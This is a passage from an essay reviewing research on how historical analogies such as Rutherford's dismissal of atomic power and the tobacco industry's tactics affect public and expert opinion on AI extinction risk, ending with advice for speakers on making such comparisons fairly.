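Russell and Yudkowsky can answer that they never used Rutherford to show that AI will be dangerous or will arrive soon. Their texts mostly support this. Russell writes in the same passage that success in AI is not certain, and is "quite unlikely" in the next few years, but that it would be prudent to prepare anyway. When he told the story in 2014, he added that none of it proves AI will be the end of the world. Yudkowsky says that a forecast of fifty years does not mean the event will happen in two.

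Understood in this way, the precedent supports their claim. A single case is enough to refute the argument that a technology can't arrive soon because a leading expert has ruled it out. The precedent also gives people who would need many years to prepare a reason not to wait for experts to agree that the technology is close.

Russell does go further when he puts a cliff in front of the bus, because he is then claiming that advanced AI could be dangerous. Rutherford's mistake suggests that AI progress may not stall, but the case for the danger depends on Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objectives. Wilbur Wright's remark about flight also shows that expert forecasts can be wrong, but nobody would cite it as evidence that a new machine might wipe out humanity.

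## What historical comparisons do to an audience

Someone who hears that Rutherford dismissed atomic power may become more worried about AI, although the story is only evidence that experts can be wrong about what is possible. Psychologists can study how much a comparison persuades people, as distinct from how much it should, by giving similar groups different texts and comparing their views afterwards. These experiments can't show whether a text moved people closer to the truth, because the truth about AI risk is in dispute.

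### Warnings that use the tobacco example

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports the most direct test of a historical comparison. Inoculation here means telling people about a misleading technique in advance so that they recognise it when they meet it.

The first experiment had 714 American participants. Four of the five groups read a mock news article that gave equal space to scientists who accept human-caused global warming and scientists who reject it. Before the article, one of these groups read about how the tobacco industry had confused the public by staging a fake debate, and another read that 97% of climate scientists agree about the cause of warming. A third group read both texts, and the fourth read neither.

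In the second experiment, with 392 Americans, the misinformation was a real petition against the scientific consensus, signed by over 31,000 people with science degrees, over 99% of whom had no expertise in climate science. The warning showed an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians called Lucky Strike cigarettes "less irritating". It said that people use similar tactics on climate change, but did not mention the petition.

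Participants in both experiments then estimated how many climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. The table shows the average estimates.

| What the group read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No warning or misinformation | 68.9% | 54.5% |
| Misinformation only | 63.5% | 44.5% |
| Tobacco warning, then misinformation | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Tobacco warning only | Not tested | 50.4% |
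| The 97% figure, then misinformation | 86.1% | Not tested |
| Both texts, then misinformation | 83.9% | Not tested |

The tobacco warning cancelled roughly all of the misinformation's effect in the first experiment and most of it in the second. But people who read the 97% figure gave much more accurate estimates than people who read about tobacco, and the warning's average benefit in the second experiment could be due to chance. The warning more clearly protected strong supporters of free markets, whom the petition had swayed most, though even that pattern explained only one or two per cent of the variation in people's answers.

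Cook and colleagues did not test the same explanation without the tobacco story, so we can't tell whether the history made a difference. The history may not be needed, because van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, found in a test of 2,167 people that a warning about politically motivated misinformation also gave some protection.

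Both experiments were about a real consensus. AI researchers have no such consensus on extinction, so a speaker who compares AI-risk sceptics with the tobacco industry may lead an audience to think that a real disagreement is staged. In the first tobacco experiment, the warning also slightly lowered people's trust in scientists who reject the climate consensus. The experiment did not test whether such a warning also lowers trust in dissenters who have good evidence.

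Later studies have been less encouraging. Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated the second experiment with 629 people in Germany and found hardly any effect from either the petition or the warning. Most participants had university degrees and already accepted climate science. The petition barely changed their views, so the warning had little to counteract. *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change: A replication study* repeated the work of Van der Linden and colleagues with 792 people and found that a warning protected people no better than telling them about the consensus.

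The largest test of the tobacco warning had 3,007 American participants and covered genetically modified (GM) food as well as the climate. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, asked participants which of four headlines they would click on. The warning raised the share who chose a reliable headline from 63.6% to 73.4% for the climate and from 57.3% to 61.3% for GM food. This was mostly because people avoided headlines that quoted unqualified "experts", rather than because they found reliable headlines more appealing. When participants then read a misleading article, the warning did not measurably protect their beliefs.

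The warning also made people slightly less likely to believe a true headline saying that 90 Nobel laureates consider GM food safe. The drop was 0.05 points on a four-point scale and could be due to chance, since it appeared for only one of the four reliable headlines. Chun and colleagues suggest that the laureates may have looked like another group of fake experts. If they are right, an audience that has just heard about tobacco companies and their physicians could become more suspicious of both Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, and a sceptic who works for an AI company.

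### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Doubters who list failed prophecies assume that people should trust the next warning less. Tornado warnings are the easiest place to study whether people do, because American forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, using a statistical model to allow for other differences. In areas where the share was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The likely explanation is that people who have sheltered for nothing are slower to shelter again, but casualty figures don't show how people responded to the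 warnings.

By contrast, in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Surveys rely on self-reports, which may explain part of the difference in results. People also define false alarms differently (Trainor et al., 2015), so a warning that forecasters count as false may not seem false to someone whose neighbour lost a roof.

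Reducing false alarms also has a drawback. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had begun to require stronger signs of a tornado before issuing a warning, which made them more likely to miss a storm and gave residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit because he associates them with deaths.

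This research applies poorly to forecasts of human extinction. People in a tornado area hear many warnings from one weather service and soon learn whether each was right. AI-risk warnings come from many people, and most have not yet been tested. The famine forecasts and the swine flu programme that doubters cite came from different experts in different fields. No study seems to have measured whether reading about such failures makes people less worried about AI or less willing to support precautions against it. The closest parallel to the weather service would be a person or organisation that kept predicting an AI disaster by a certain date and kept being wrong. People might well stop listening to that forecaster, as they apparently do with some tornado warnings.

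The forecasters' remedy does not work here either. Forecasters can adjust the level of evidence they require by comparing thousands of warnings with thousands of storms, which is impossible for an event that would happen only once.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Several studies have tested AI-risk messages, but none seems to have shown one group a message with a historical comparison and another group the same message without it. We can therefore learn from them how people respond to alarming messages in general, but not how a comparison with Galileo, tobacco or Rutherford changes that response.

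The largest study is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three online experiments and 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about problems such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more.

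This is good evidence against the claim that stories of doom distract the public from present harms. A post on the website LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and concludes that the claim "simply is not true". That is too broad, because critics such as Kayser-Bril are mainly concerned with what governments do. A minister has limited time and staff, so one AI bill may displace another even if voters worry about both problems. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

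Reading about catastrophe for less than an hour can change some opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37. (A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, so it measures the strength of the evidence and not the size of the change.)

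It was unclear whether the same readers changed their views on humans losing control of AI, which is the central claim of most extinction warnings. The study also compared their answers only with those they had given about an hour earlier. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

The main part of the study, with 718 other participants, found that describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style. Older research on metaphor, however, suggests that wording can matter. *From tools to thieves* (2025) describes experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast". A historical comparison is partly wording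 and partly argument, so we can't tell from either result how one would affect an audience.

A study by campaigners suggests that extinction is a poor theme for getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. But the study had no control group, and a message can rank last and still persuade people. The researchers also did not count how many participants later signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

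Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest why a precedent might help. They think the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on the United States, influenced public opinion partly because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People have no equivalent memory of an AI disaster. A historical comparison might give them something familiar to picture instead, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not test this idea. If it is right, a vivid comparison could persuade people just as well when the resemblance is superficial.

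Experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The experts rated an extract by Stuart Russell about alignment most favourably.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a 2023 poll, against about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Everyone in both polls read the comparison, so the figures can't show how much it contributed to agreement. A pollster could easily test this by giving half the sample a version without pandemics and nuclear war.

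### Does calling people deniers harden them?

Many writers on climate change think that calling doubters "deniers" affects how they respond to evidence, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. An experimenter would have to call some doubters "deniers" and others "sceptics", give both groups the same evidence, and compare how their views changed.

The best-known prediction comes from the psychologist Dan Kahan, who argued on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that when a science communicator speaks of "climate change deniers", many ordinary people, including open-minded ones, may stop seeing the speaker as credible. He inferred this from experiments on how cultural loyalties affect people's views of vaccines and expert opinion, but those experiments did not vary the label. The Conversation's *Deniers vs alarmists* argues that every label in the climate debate, including "alarmist",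 can divide people. That is also plausible, but the article does not measure the effect.

Zhou (2016), writing on the climate science website RealClimate, describes a "backfire effect", in which people argue against unwelcome information and become surer of their original view. This could happen to someone who hears the word "denier", but later and larger studies of factual corrections have seldom found the effect, so the word is not known to harden doubters. There is still adequate reason to avoid the word, because it makes an accusation about someone's reasons that the speaker usually can't prove.

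### Using a comparison fairly

The experiments support giving the current evidence as well as the comparison, because the 97% figure corrected people's estimates better than the tobacco story did. For AI risk, a speaker should give the spread of expert estimates, not just the median or the most alarming expert's view. Because a warning about fake experts may make people suspicious of real ones, the speaker should also explain how to tell them apart, for instance by asking whether a person has done relevant research and whether outsiders can check it. Current evidence gives speakers no reason to fear that mentioning extinction will make an audience stop caring about present harms.

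Other advice rests more on fairness than on experiments. A speaker should state the differences between the two cases as well as the similarities. The comparison can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, points out that finding a successful nuclear policy unlikely to work for AI is itself a useful lesson. A doubter who lists failed prophecies should also mention some warnings that proved correct. Nobody seems to have tested whether such admissions make a speaker more or less persuasive, but these admissions help listeners judge the comparison.

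A fair version of the tobacco comparison might read: "Investors in AI have paid for a campaign against state AI laws, and tobacco companies also fought regulation. The tobacco companies' internal documents show that they privately accepted the danger they publicly denied. Nobody has published documents like that from an AI company."
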